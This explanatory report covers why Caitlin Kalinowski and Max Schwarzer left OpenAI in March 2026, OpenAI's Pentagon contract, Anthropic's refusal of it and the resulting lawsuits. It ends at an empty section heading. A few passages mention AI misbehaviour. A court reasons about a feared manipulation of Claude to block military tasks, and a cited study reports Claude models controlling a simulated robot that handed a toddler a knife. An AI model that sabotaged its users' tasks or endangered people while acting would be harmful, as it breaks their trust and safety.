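# The departures of Caitlin Kalinowski and Max Schwarzer from OpenAI and the contest with Anthropic for staff in 2026

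## What was the Pentagon deal, and why did it divide OpenAI and Anthropic?

Caitlin Kalinowski and Max Schwarzer left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the first week of March 2026. Kalinowski, who led hardware work, resigned, and Schwarzer, a vice president of research, went to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. On February 27, OpenAI had agreed to deploy its AI models on the classified systems of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), a day after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The Wall Street Journal reported around March 10 that both people had cited values and principles, and concluded that values have often mattered more than money in the contest for AI talent. How far the departures support that conclusion depends partly on what OpenAI signed and what Anthropic turned down.

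Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI vice president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees who wanted a company more focused on safety. Anthropic's main product is the AI model Claude. Like Google DeepMind, both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. They hire from the same small pool of researchers. Schwarzer worked on post-training, the stage after initial training in which staff teach a model to reason, follow instructions and behave as intended. Both companies pay partly in equity (shares, or rights to shares), so an employee's earnings depend a good deal on how the company does.

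### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Anthropic did classified work before OpenAI did. The fullest account of that work and the dispute that ended it is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

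OpenAI, Google and xAI signed contracts of the same size that month, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Intercept, which published the article, obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". So Anthropic had no general objection to military work, and by January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which were Anthropic's two red lines.

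The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the military use Claude for anything the law permits. Negotiators and commentators have called this standard "all lawful uses", "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write the clause into every contract for AI services, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 until March 4, 2026.

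The Pentagon's concern was who would make operational decisions. Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but an official planning for a war would understandably dislike having to call a supplier for an exception.

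In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each of Anthropic's red lines. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, but argued that current models are not reliable enough to power them, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. Better technology could remove this objection but not the one to surveillance, which was about the law. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at huge scale. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes does not prevent such surveillance if it is already legal.

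Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what is needed for national security. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". On the morning of the deadline, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the company had rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. O'Brien (2026) noted for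 the Associated Press that Anthropic was still not withdrawing from the talks.

At 3:47 p.m., before the five o'clock deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which restricts the use of a company's products in Pentagon work. Congress wrote the law behind it for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Amodei said that no American company had ever received the label. Hegseth also declared that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

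The formal letter of designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3 and Anthropic received the next day, was narrower. It applied to customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, as Amodei (2026) explained on March 5 in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Negotiations were still under way. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft with the comment "I think we are very close here".

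Even so, the threat to Anthropic's business was serious. The company later told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect again, and no one contradicted this. Anyone who joined Anthropic in early March took equity in a company facing that risk.

### What OpenAI signed

A few hours after Hegseth's post, he and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude, according to *All Lawful Use*, an essay about the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Altman said he too had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This puzzled observers, because Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for insisting on those guarantees, and they suspected that OpenAI had settled for something weaker.

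OpenAI answered the next day by publishing part of the contract with a long defense of it. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. On paper, that is one more than Anthropic had. The contract, however, grants use "for all lawful purposes", and each limit in the extract refers back to existing law or policy:

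- **Weapons.** The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must first go through testing under a Pentagon directive of January 2023.
- **Surveillance.** The Pentagon may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other authorities.
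- **Policing.** Domestic law enforcement is off limits except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it.

OpenAI also cited protections beyond this wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer), and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around a model, including classifiers (automated filters that check how people are using it). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved, and the company could end the contract if the government broke it. OpenAI claimed that these terms gave the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

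This argument has some merit. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce them and no direct view of what the military did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. OpenAI's arrangement, if it works as described, would let the company see and block violations. But the safety stack appears only in OpenAI's description of the deal, not in the contract paragraphs it released. Those paragraphs also leave open who prevails if a classifier blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful.

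Critics objected to the word "lawful". A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring seems to allow monitoring under some constraint, and it is doubtful that "private information" covers records that data brokers sell to anybody. The weapons clause is similarly weak because it applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. In an internal memo of February 27, which the news site The Information published on March 4, Amodei reportedly called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them "straight up lies".

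OpenAI replied that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. It also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so it would not loosen if the government later relaxed the rules. This addresses future changes in the law better than it addresses Amodei's complaint, which was about present law. Even on future law, the extract is less clear than OpenAI's reply, because it cites a dated version of the weapons directive but cites the surveillance authorities only by name.

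Both companies said they opposed the same two uses. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid them whether or not they were legal, but had little means of checking compliance. OpenAI accepted the legal standard and relied on its own technical control and the Pentagon's assurances about what the law already prohibits. OpenAI also told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked for the same terms to be offered to every lab.

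### The March 2 amendment

Altman responded to the criticism within days. On Monday, March 2, he announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding to the agreement "to make our principles very clear", as The Intercept (2026) reported. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The wording also states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement.

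The reference to commercially acquired information matters most because Amodei had used bought data on February 26 as his main example of surveillance that is legal but should not happen, and the original OpenAI text had not mentioned it. Three days after Anthropic's designation, OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic had been asking for on this point. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. The assurance about the NSA appears in OpenAI's announcement but not in the new contract language it quoted. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

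Neither Kalinowski, who objected to the Pentagon deal when she resigned, nor Schwarzer left while the first version stood alone. The amendment came before both departures:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms. |
| February 27 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation. OpenAI and the Pentagon announce their agreement. |
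| February 28 | OpenAI publishes extracts from the contract. |
| **March 2** | **Altman announces the amendment on surveillance.** |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation. |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the letter. The Information publishes Amodei's internal memo. |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Amodei says Anthropic will go to court. |
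| **By March 7** | **Schwarzer has left for Anthropic and Kalinowski has resigned.** |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 10–11 | The Wall Street Journal reports on the two departures. |

### The contract and the lawsuits in late 2026

OpenAI's models have since replaced Claude in much of its Pentagon work. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", but he was not a neutral judge, since he had led the negotiations against Anthropic.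 The Pentagon was also using xAI's model Grok, and Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on any single supplier.

The exact terms OpenAI agreed to are still in dispute. The released files include an updated version of its 2025 contract with a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded version of that contract three weeks before the February 27 announcement. OpenAI says that the version with the clause was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not include it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the version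 with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI.

Training a model to refuse as little as possible would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for national security work. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI signed the clause.

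Anthropic's lawsuits have produced opposite results because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust". Lin granted a permanent injunction but stressed that the Pentagon may still choose any supplier it likes.

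The case in Washington concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which companies go directly to the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit. According to Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined to suspend the designation in April, citing an active military conflict, and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

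Lin had found no support in the record for such a fear. On the evidence before her, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. The appeals court gave the defense secretary far more latitude to act on a suspicion. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

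On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

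## Why did Caitlin Kalinowski resign?

Kalinowski announced her resignation on X and LinkedIn on Saturday, March 7, eight days after the Pentagon deal. She complained that OpenAI had rushed the deal and announced it before settling the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She did not object to military work as such. She named no new employer at the time, but in August she reportedly joined Anthropic.

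### What her job was

Kalinowski is a mechanical engineer. She worked at Apple for nearly six years, where she was a technical lead on the Mac Pro and MacBook Air, and then spent more than nine years on virtual reality headsets at Oculus, which Meta owns. She was Meta's first consumer electronics hire, according to *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, a May 2026 podcast interview from Lenny's Newsletter. From March 2022 she led the team behind Orion, augmented reality glasses that lay digital images over what the wearer sees. Meta showed the prototype in September 2024, and she left for OpenAI that November.

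Her title at OpenAI caused some confusion. In the LinkedIn post announcing her new job, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project*, she wrote that she was joining "to lead robotics and consumer hardware". Much of the press still described her that way when she resigned. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) called her "head of robotics and consumer hardware", and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) called her the company's "most senior hardware executive".

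OpenAI disputed that Kalinowski had been head of all robotics in a March 9 statement, now at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). The company said that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within its robotics division, was not a researcher, and did not lead robotics engineering. Aditya Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder headed a separate one for consumer hardware.

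On March 8, a correction to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) changed Kalinowski's title from "head of robotics" to "robotics hardware lead". The correction agrees with what some reporters had already written. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, had described her on March 7 as the leader of "hardware and robotics operations teams". OpenAI had hired her to lead hardware under Ramesh, a vice president of research whose group was building AI systems that simulate the physical world. OpenAI did have an interest in making her sound less senior. The Next Web reported that ChatGPT uninstalls had risen 295% after the Pentagon deal, and the departure of a "robotics chief" made the story worse.

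Her formal title was "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to people of very different seniority. NPR used that title in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), carried by Michigan Public, and added that her work included hiring as the robotics organization grew. So she was a senior manager who built up the hardware side of robotics, below the head of the division. The grander label probably comes from her own 2024 post. By March 2026 someone else was running consumer hardware, so either her job narrowed after she arrived or the post described it generously.

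Kalinowski's resignation is better evidence of how the decision to make the Pentagon deal looked to a senior employee than of what the contract allowed. She did not train the models that OpenAI was supplying, and nothing public suggests that she took part in the negotiations. The deal covered models running in the cloud, not robots.

### What she objected to

Kalinowski began her explanation by conceding that "AI has an important role in national security." The rest of her argument depends on this. Someone who thought AI companies should stay out of defense would not have written it, and would have had grounds to leave OpenAI earlier, since the company had been under contract to the Pentagon since the previous summer.

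She then named two uses of AI. One was surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic had both drawn their red line at *mass* surveillance, which depends on scale, whereas Kalinowski's standard depends on court oversight. It would rule out the warrantless bulk purchase of data that worried Amodei, and also the monitoring of one person without a court's approval, which is not mass surveillance. OpenAI's amendment of March 2 dealt with purchased data, but the wording OpenAI published did not require a judge to approve anything.

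The other use was "lethal autonomy without human authorization", meaning a weapon that kills without a person approving it. Kalinowski's wording concerns who authorizes the killing, which a more accurate weapon would not settle. Unlike Amodei, she made no argument about the reliability of current models. OpenAI's contract left the question of authorization to existing law and policy.

Her statement about these two uses was milder than many headlines suggested. She called them "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", but she did not accuse OpenAI of agreeing to cross them or say that it should have turned the Pentagon down.

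Kalinowski also wrote that the decision "was about principle, not people". She said she had "deep respect for Sam and the team" and was proud of their work, so by her account she had no quarrel with Altman or her managers. She didn't explain the principle until a follow-up post on X, where she called it "a governance concern first and foremost", meaning a concern about how a company makes and checks its decisions. Reuters reported her as saying that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", and that such matters were too important to rush.

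OpenAI conceded many of the facts. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Next Web, and Goldman noted that he had also acknowledged that the rollout looked "opportunistic". The company had to amend the surveillance terms three days after announcing the agreement. The first version, which OpenAI published within a day, did contain limits, but they did not cover commercially purchased data.

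The Intercept obtained a contract document dated February 6, which suggests the deal may have been less hurried than it seemed. If the two sides had been working on terms for weeks, it was mostly the announcement that was rushed. That would hardly weaken Kalinowski's complaint, because OpenAI would have had time for the discussion she thought was missing.

### Process or military work?

Kalinowski's posts suggest that she objected to the way OpenAI went about its deal with the Pentagon rather than to military work itself. A slower decision with firm limits might have been enough for her, even if OpenAI had still signed, whereas only canceling the deal would have satisfied someone opposed to military work. The Decoder's statement that she resigned "over the company's military collaboration" is too broad. Reuters was closer when it wrote that, in her view, OpenAI had not taken enough time.

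Her later comments also fit this reading, since an opponent of defense technology would be very unlikely to give advice on how to arm a country. In the May interview, according to Lenny's Newsletter, she predicted that war would probably change more than consumer electronics over the next two years, and argued for spending far more on drones than on aircraft carriers.

She has also sat since 2019 on the board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, according to Fintool's *Caitlin Kalinowski*. Axon (2026) nominated her for another term after she left OpenAI, and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that shareholders elected her and the other eight nominees on May 28. Her board seat is consistent with her demand for human authorization, since a police officer decides when to fire a Taser, but it is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of supplying the state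 with weapons or cameras.

Still, her complaint was partly about substance. If haste had been her only concern, she could have said so without mentioning surveillance or weapons. She specified judicial oversight and human authorization, which indicated what she thought deliberation should protect. She probably would not have been content with a long, careful process that ended by allowing surveillance and weapons without those safeguards. But she never said what contract wording she would have accepted, whereas Amodei negotiated for months over specific terms and refused them because of what they permitted.

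Kalinowski left over a process that Altman had already admitted was poor. By March 7 he had, in effect, apologized, and he had changed the contract. She may have resigned anyway because the amendment illustrated her complaint that OpenAI made the commitment first and wrote part of the limits afterward. She may also have thought that changing one contract would not change how the company decided the next one. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because she did not make this argument or mention the amendment in the posts that reporters quoted.

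All of this relies on Kalinowski's public account. People often write politely about a company they are leaving, particularly in a small industry, and she may have been harsher in private. Reuters could not immediately reach her for comment. But no one has produced evidence of a different motive, and OpenAI did not suggest one.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI confirmed the resignation the same day. A spokesperson said the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and made clear the company's red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The company recognized that people had "strong views" and promised to keep discussing the issues with employees, government and civil society.

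In its statement, OpenAI defended the deal's terms, but Kalinowski had mainly criticized how the company reached it. OpenAI did not say who had reviewed the terms before the announcement or whether staff could object. Its promise of further discussion came closest to answering her, but that discussion would take place after the deal was made.

The statement also made the red lines sound stricter than they were. A week earlier, OpenAI had promised no *mass* domestic surveillance, and the amendment prohibited only intentional surveillance. The published weapons clause did not ban autonomous weapons outright either. The spokesperson's one-sentence summary left out these qualifications, which were what the public argument was about. Someone who read only this reply might have concluded that Kalinowski resigned over uses OpenAI had already ruled out completely.

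On March 9, Oreskovic (2026), in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*, interpreted Kalinowski's resignation as a sign that the controversy was not dying down. OpenAI issued a correction of her job title the same day. The correction appears to be accurate, but her criticism did not depend on her rank.

### What happened to OpenAI's robotics work

OpenAI had only recently returned to robotics when Kalinowski left, having disbanded an earlier team after it taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. During her 16 months at the company, she helped build up a San Francisco laboratory where, The Next Web reported, about 100 data collectors were training a robotic arm to do household tasks. The outlet judged that her departure left the effort without its most experienced hardware leader.

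OpenAI does not appear to have announced a successor to Kalinowski. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, stated on March 9 that the company had no plans to replace her, but no other outlet seems to have confirmed this. The site also said it was unclear who would lead the hardware and robotics team. According to OpenAI, Ramesh already led the division, so Kalinowski's departure left a gap in hardware and operations rather than in the division's leadership.

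After Kalinowski left, OpenAI was "actively rebuilding its robotics division" and hiring hardware and machine learning engineers, according to *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, a short digest item in Daily News. Outsiders cannot tell how much her absence slowed this work.

OpenAI's general-purpose models have meanwhile become good at controlling robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from this year in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialized robot-control models at handling objects. Because Astra was not built specifically for robots, its success is little evidence of how the division fared without Kalinowski, but it suggests that a company's progress in robotics now depends partly on researchers who don't work on hardware.

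### Her move to Anthropic

When she resigned, Kalinowski wrote that she was "taking a little time" but remained focused on "building responsible physical AI", meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. In the May interview she gave a commercial reason for this focus. She expected what people can do with AI "behind a keyboard" to reach a limit, and robotics and manufacturing to come next.

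She joined Anthropic in August, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, an August 11 article on the contest for robotics talent published by the Chinese technology site IT168. The article attributes the news to The Information and Fortune. Daily News adds that she is a member of the technical staff and will do research. OpenAI had stressed that she was not a researcher, but she held the same title there, so it is little guide to her new duties.

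Anthropic was becoming a better fit for a hardware engineer. Later in August it released a standard that lets AI models, including its competitors', send commands to laboratory and factory equipment. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) described this as the company's first step into physical AI. Kalinowski had joined only weeks earlier, too late to have contributed much to the standard.

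There is plenty of work on the "responsible" part too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, found in December that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real home.

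Neither report of Kalinowski's hiring gives her reasons for choosing Anthropic. Its stand against the Pentagon and the chance to start a hardware effort at a leading AI company may each have attracted her. She spent five months between the two jobs, and what she wrote in March explains only why she left OpenAI.

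## Why did Max Schwarzer move to Anthropic?

Schwarzer announced on X on March 3 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, where he would return to hands-on research. He gave mostly professional reasons and, unlike Kalinowski, did not mention the Pentagon. The only evidence that the Pentagon deal influenced him is his timing and a couple of ambiguous phrases.

### From Atari games to GPT-5

Schwarzer specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward when it does well. As a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, he tried to make such programs learn from less experience. He and five co-authors wrote *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), about a program that learns an Atari video game from roughly two hours of play. The program beat the recorded human score on 12 of 26 games.

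He explained part of the method in an interview with the podcast TalkRL (2023). A neural network that trains for a long time gradually loses its ability to learn. To avoid this, Schwarzer and his colleagues periodically erased most of what the network had learned and let it relearn from its stored experience. He also said that RL would be "extremely valuable" for language models once they had to interact with something, for example by using tools.

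He joined OpenAI that November, a few months before finishing his doctorate, and worked on a project code-named Strawberry. It combined language models with reinforcement learning, which Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls a "holy grail" for many AI labs. The project led to o1, which OpenAI released in the fall of 2024. Unlike earlier models, which began answering immediately, o1 first works through a problem in intermediate steps, which OpenAI described as "slower, more deliberate reasoning".

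OpenAI credited Schwarzer as one of 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, and Jerry Tworek as overall lead. Schwarzer says the first public version grew out of one of his "derisking runs", trial runs that test an idea before a company commits to it. He then led post-training for o1 and its successor, o3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, o3 could use the tools in ChatGPT and reason about images as well as text.

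Schwarzer took over the whole post-training team in March 2025 and became a vice president of research in September, less than two years after arriving as a new graduate. Under him the team delivered GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3-Codex.

### Why a competitor would want him

Other companies were pursuing the people behind o1 months before the Pentagon deal. Less than a year after the model came out, TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* described o1's 21 foundational researchers as the "most highly sought-after talent".

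Researchers like Schwarzer are valuable partly because they know which training methods failed. Companies announce the methods that worked, at least in outline, but seldom the ones they abandoned, so a competitor may spend months and a lot of computing power discovering the same failures. Schwarzer had seen both kinds of method during more than two years at OpenAI.

He also had a reputation for careful experiments. In RL, the same program can do well or badly depending on its random starting point, and Schwarzer told TalkRL that a researcher who gets lucky twice can waste three months on a useless idea. The same mistake at a frontier lab would waste much more expensive experiments. OpenAI advertised a post-training job, *Researcher, Artifacts, Agent Post-Training*, for people who like problems where "the signal is noisy" and who have "research taste", meaning good judgment about which questions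 and experiments are worth the effort.

However, there was a limit to what Schwarzer could bring to Anthropic. He could not lawfully take OpenAI's code or confidential documents, and general ideas spread quickly anyway. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, pointed out in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that reasoning methods had reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months. Schwarzer was also not going to run post-training at Anthropic. In the short term, his move probably hurt OpenAI more than it helped Anthropic, because OpenAI had to replace the head of a team that worked on every major model.

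### What he wrote

Schwarzer's post is longer and warmer than the parts most outlets quoted. The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic* printed it in full. About half of the post lists things he was proud of and people he had enjoyed working with. He thanked Altman and three other leaders, including chief research officer Mark Chen, and called OpenAI's researchers some of the most talented he had ever met.

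Schwarzer wrote that after a year of leading post-training he was "longing to start fresh" and return to technical work as an individual contributor, without managing a team. He had been considering this "for quite some time". At Anthropic he would get "back into the weeds" of reinforcement learning research and rejoin many of the people he most trusted, who had moved there over the previous couple of years. He also wrote that Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values" had impressed him.

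Schwarzer's wish to do research explains why he gave up managing, but not why he changed companies. OpenAI employs many individual contributors and would presumably have found a research job for someone with his record. His other two reasons, the people and the company's qualities, must explain why he chose Anthropic. He listed values among those qualities but did not say which ones he meant.

He did not mention the Pentagon, weapons, surveillance or the government anywhere in the complete post, but some press reports linked his move to the Pentagon controversy. The Stack did so in its headline, *Research chief leaves OpenAI as Altman battles Pentagon fallout*, while exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) treated the move as ordinary personnel news. The Times of India's "hours after" is wrong if it refers to the original deal, which was four days old.

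### Did the Pentagon deal prompt the move?

The timing is the main reason to think that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced Schwarzer's move. The Wall Street Journal reported that he resigned the day after Altman announced the amendment on surveillance (reposted as *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*, Low 2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic that same Tuesday. When Schwarzer wrote that he looked forward to "supporting my friends there at this important time", Anthropic was in a fight with the government that could cost it billions of dollars. Many readers would have taken his words to refer to the dispute, and he must have known that.

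Schwarzer also went ahead with the move after Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. Either he expected the threat to pass or he was willing to accept it. That suggests some commitment to the company, though someone who had accepted an offer in January would have faced the same choice.

But four days is very little time to leave a vice president's job and arrange another. Senior moves usually take weeks because they involve several conversations, an offer, negotiation over pay and a talk with the current employer. Anthropic could have moved faster for a well-known researcher whose friends already worked there, so he could have decided over the weekend, but the talks more likely began before the deal. Schwarzer had also just reached a year as head of post-training, a natural point to stop.

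The phrase about an "important time" is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI researchers often talk this way. When Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined Anthropic in May, he wrote that the next few years "will be especially formative" and that he was excited to "get back to R&D", according to CRN's *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026). He seems to have been referring to the progress of the technology. Schwarzer may have meant the same thing, or both things at once.

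"Values" is just as vague. It could refer to Anthropic's red lines, its emphasis on safety, or how its researchers treat each other. In the 2023 interview, while discussing artificial general intelligence, Schwarzer worried that AI would take over office jobs and leave people with farm work, and he wanted researchers to automate the worst jobs as fast as possible. So well before the Pentagon dispute, he had opinions about what AI should be for that were unrelated to weapons.

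Schwarzer may also have been put off by OpenAI's focus on products, over which researchers had been leaving since before the Pentagon deal. Tworek, who had led the work on o1, left in January to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Before the deal, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quoted a person who found "blue-sky research" there "quite tough". Chen rejected this and said that foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. Schwarzer did not make the complaint himself, and OpenAI was not neglecting RL. Still, Tworek had led Schwarzer's biggest project, and his departure two months earlier may have made it easier for Schwarzer to leave.

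Schwarzer's silence about the Pentagon deal is hard to interpret. People who leave for a direct competitor have good reasons to be polite, and he was leaving a team he liked. But a few days later, Kalinowski criticized the deal and praised Altman in the same short statement. If the deal had been Schwarzer's main reason for leaving, he could have said so mildly.

The professional explanation is therefore better supported, at least for his decision to stop managing. By his own account, Anthropic's values played some part in his choice of employer. It is unknown whether the Pentagon deal did too. The deal may have removed his last doubts about a move he was already arranging, which would fit the timing and everything he wrote.

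The dates of his first interview and his offer would settle most of the question of why he moved. If he accepted before February 27, the deal cannot have caused the move, although Anthropic's longer argument with the Pentagon might have contributed. If he first called Anthropic that weekend, his old wish to do research would explain why he was ready to leave, but the deal would be the obvious reason for the timing. It would also help to know whether he asked for a research job at OpenAI and what his managers offered. Both companies must know some of this, but neither appears to have made it public.

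### John Schulman's move in 2024

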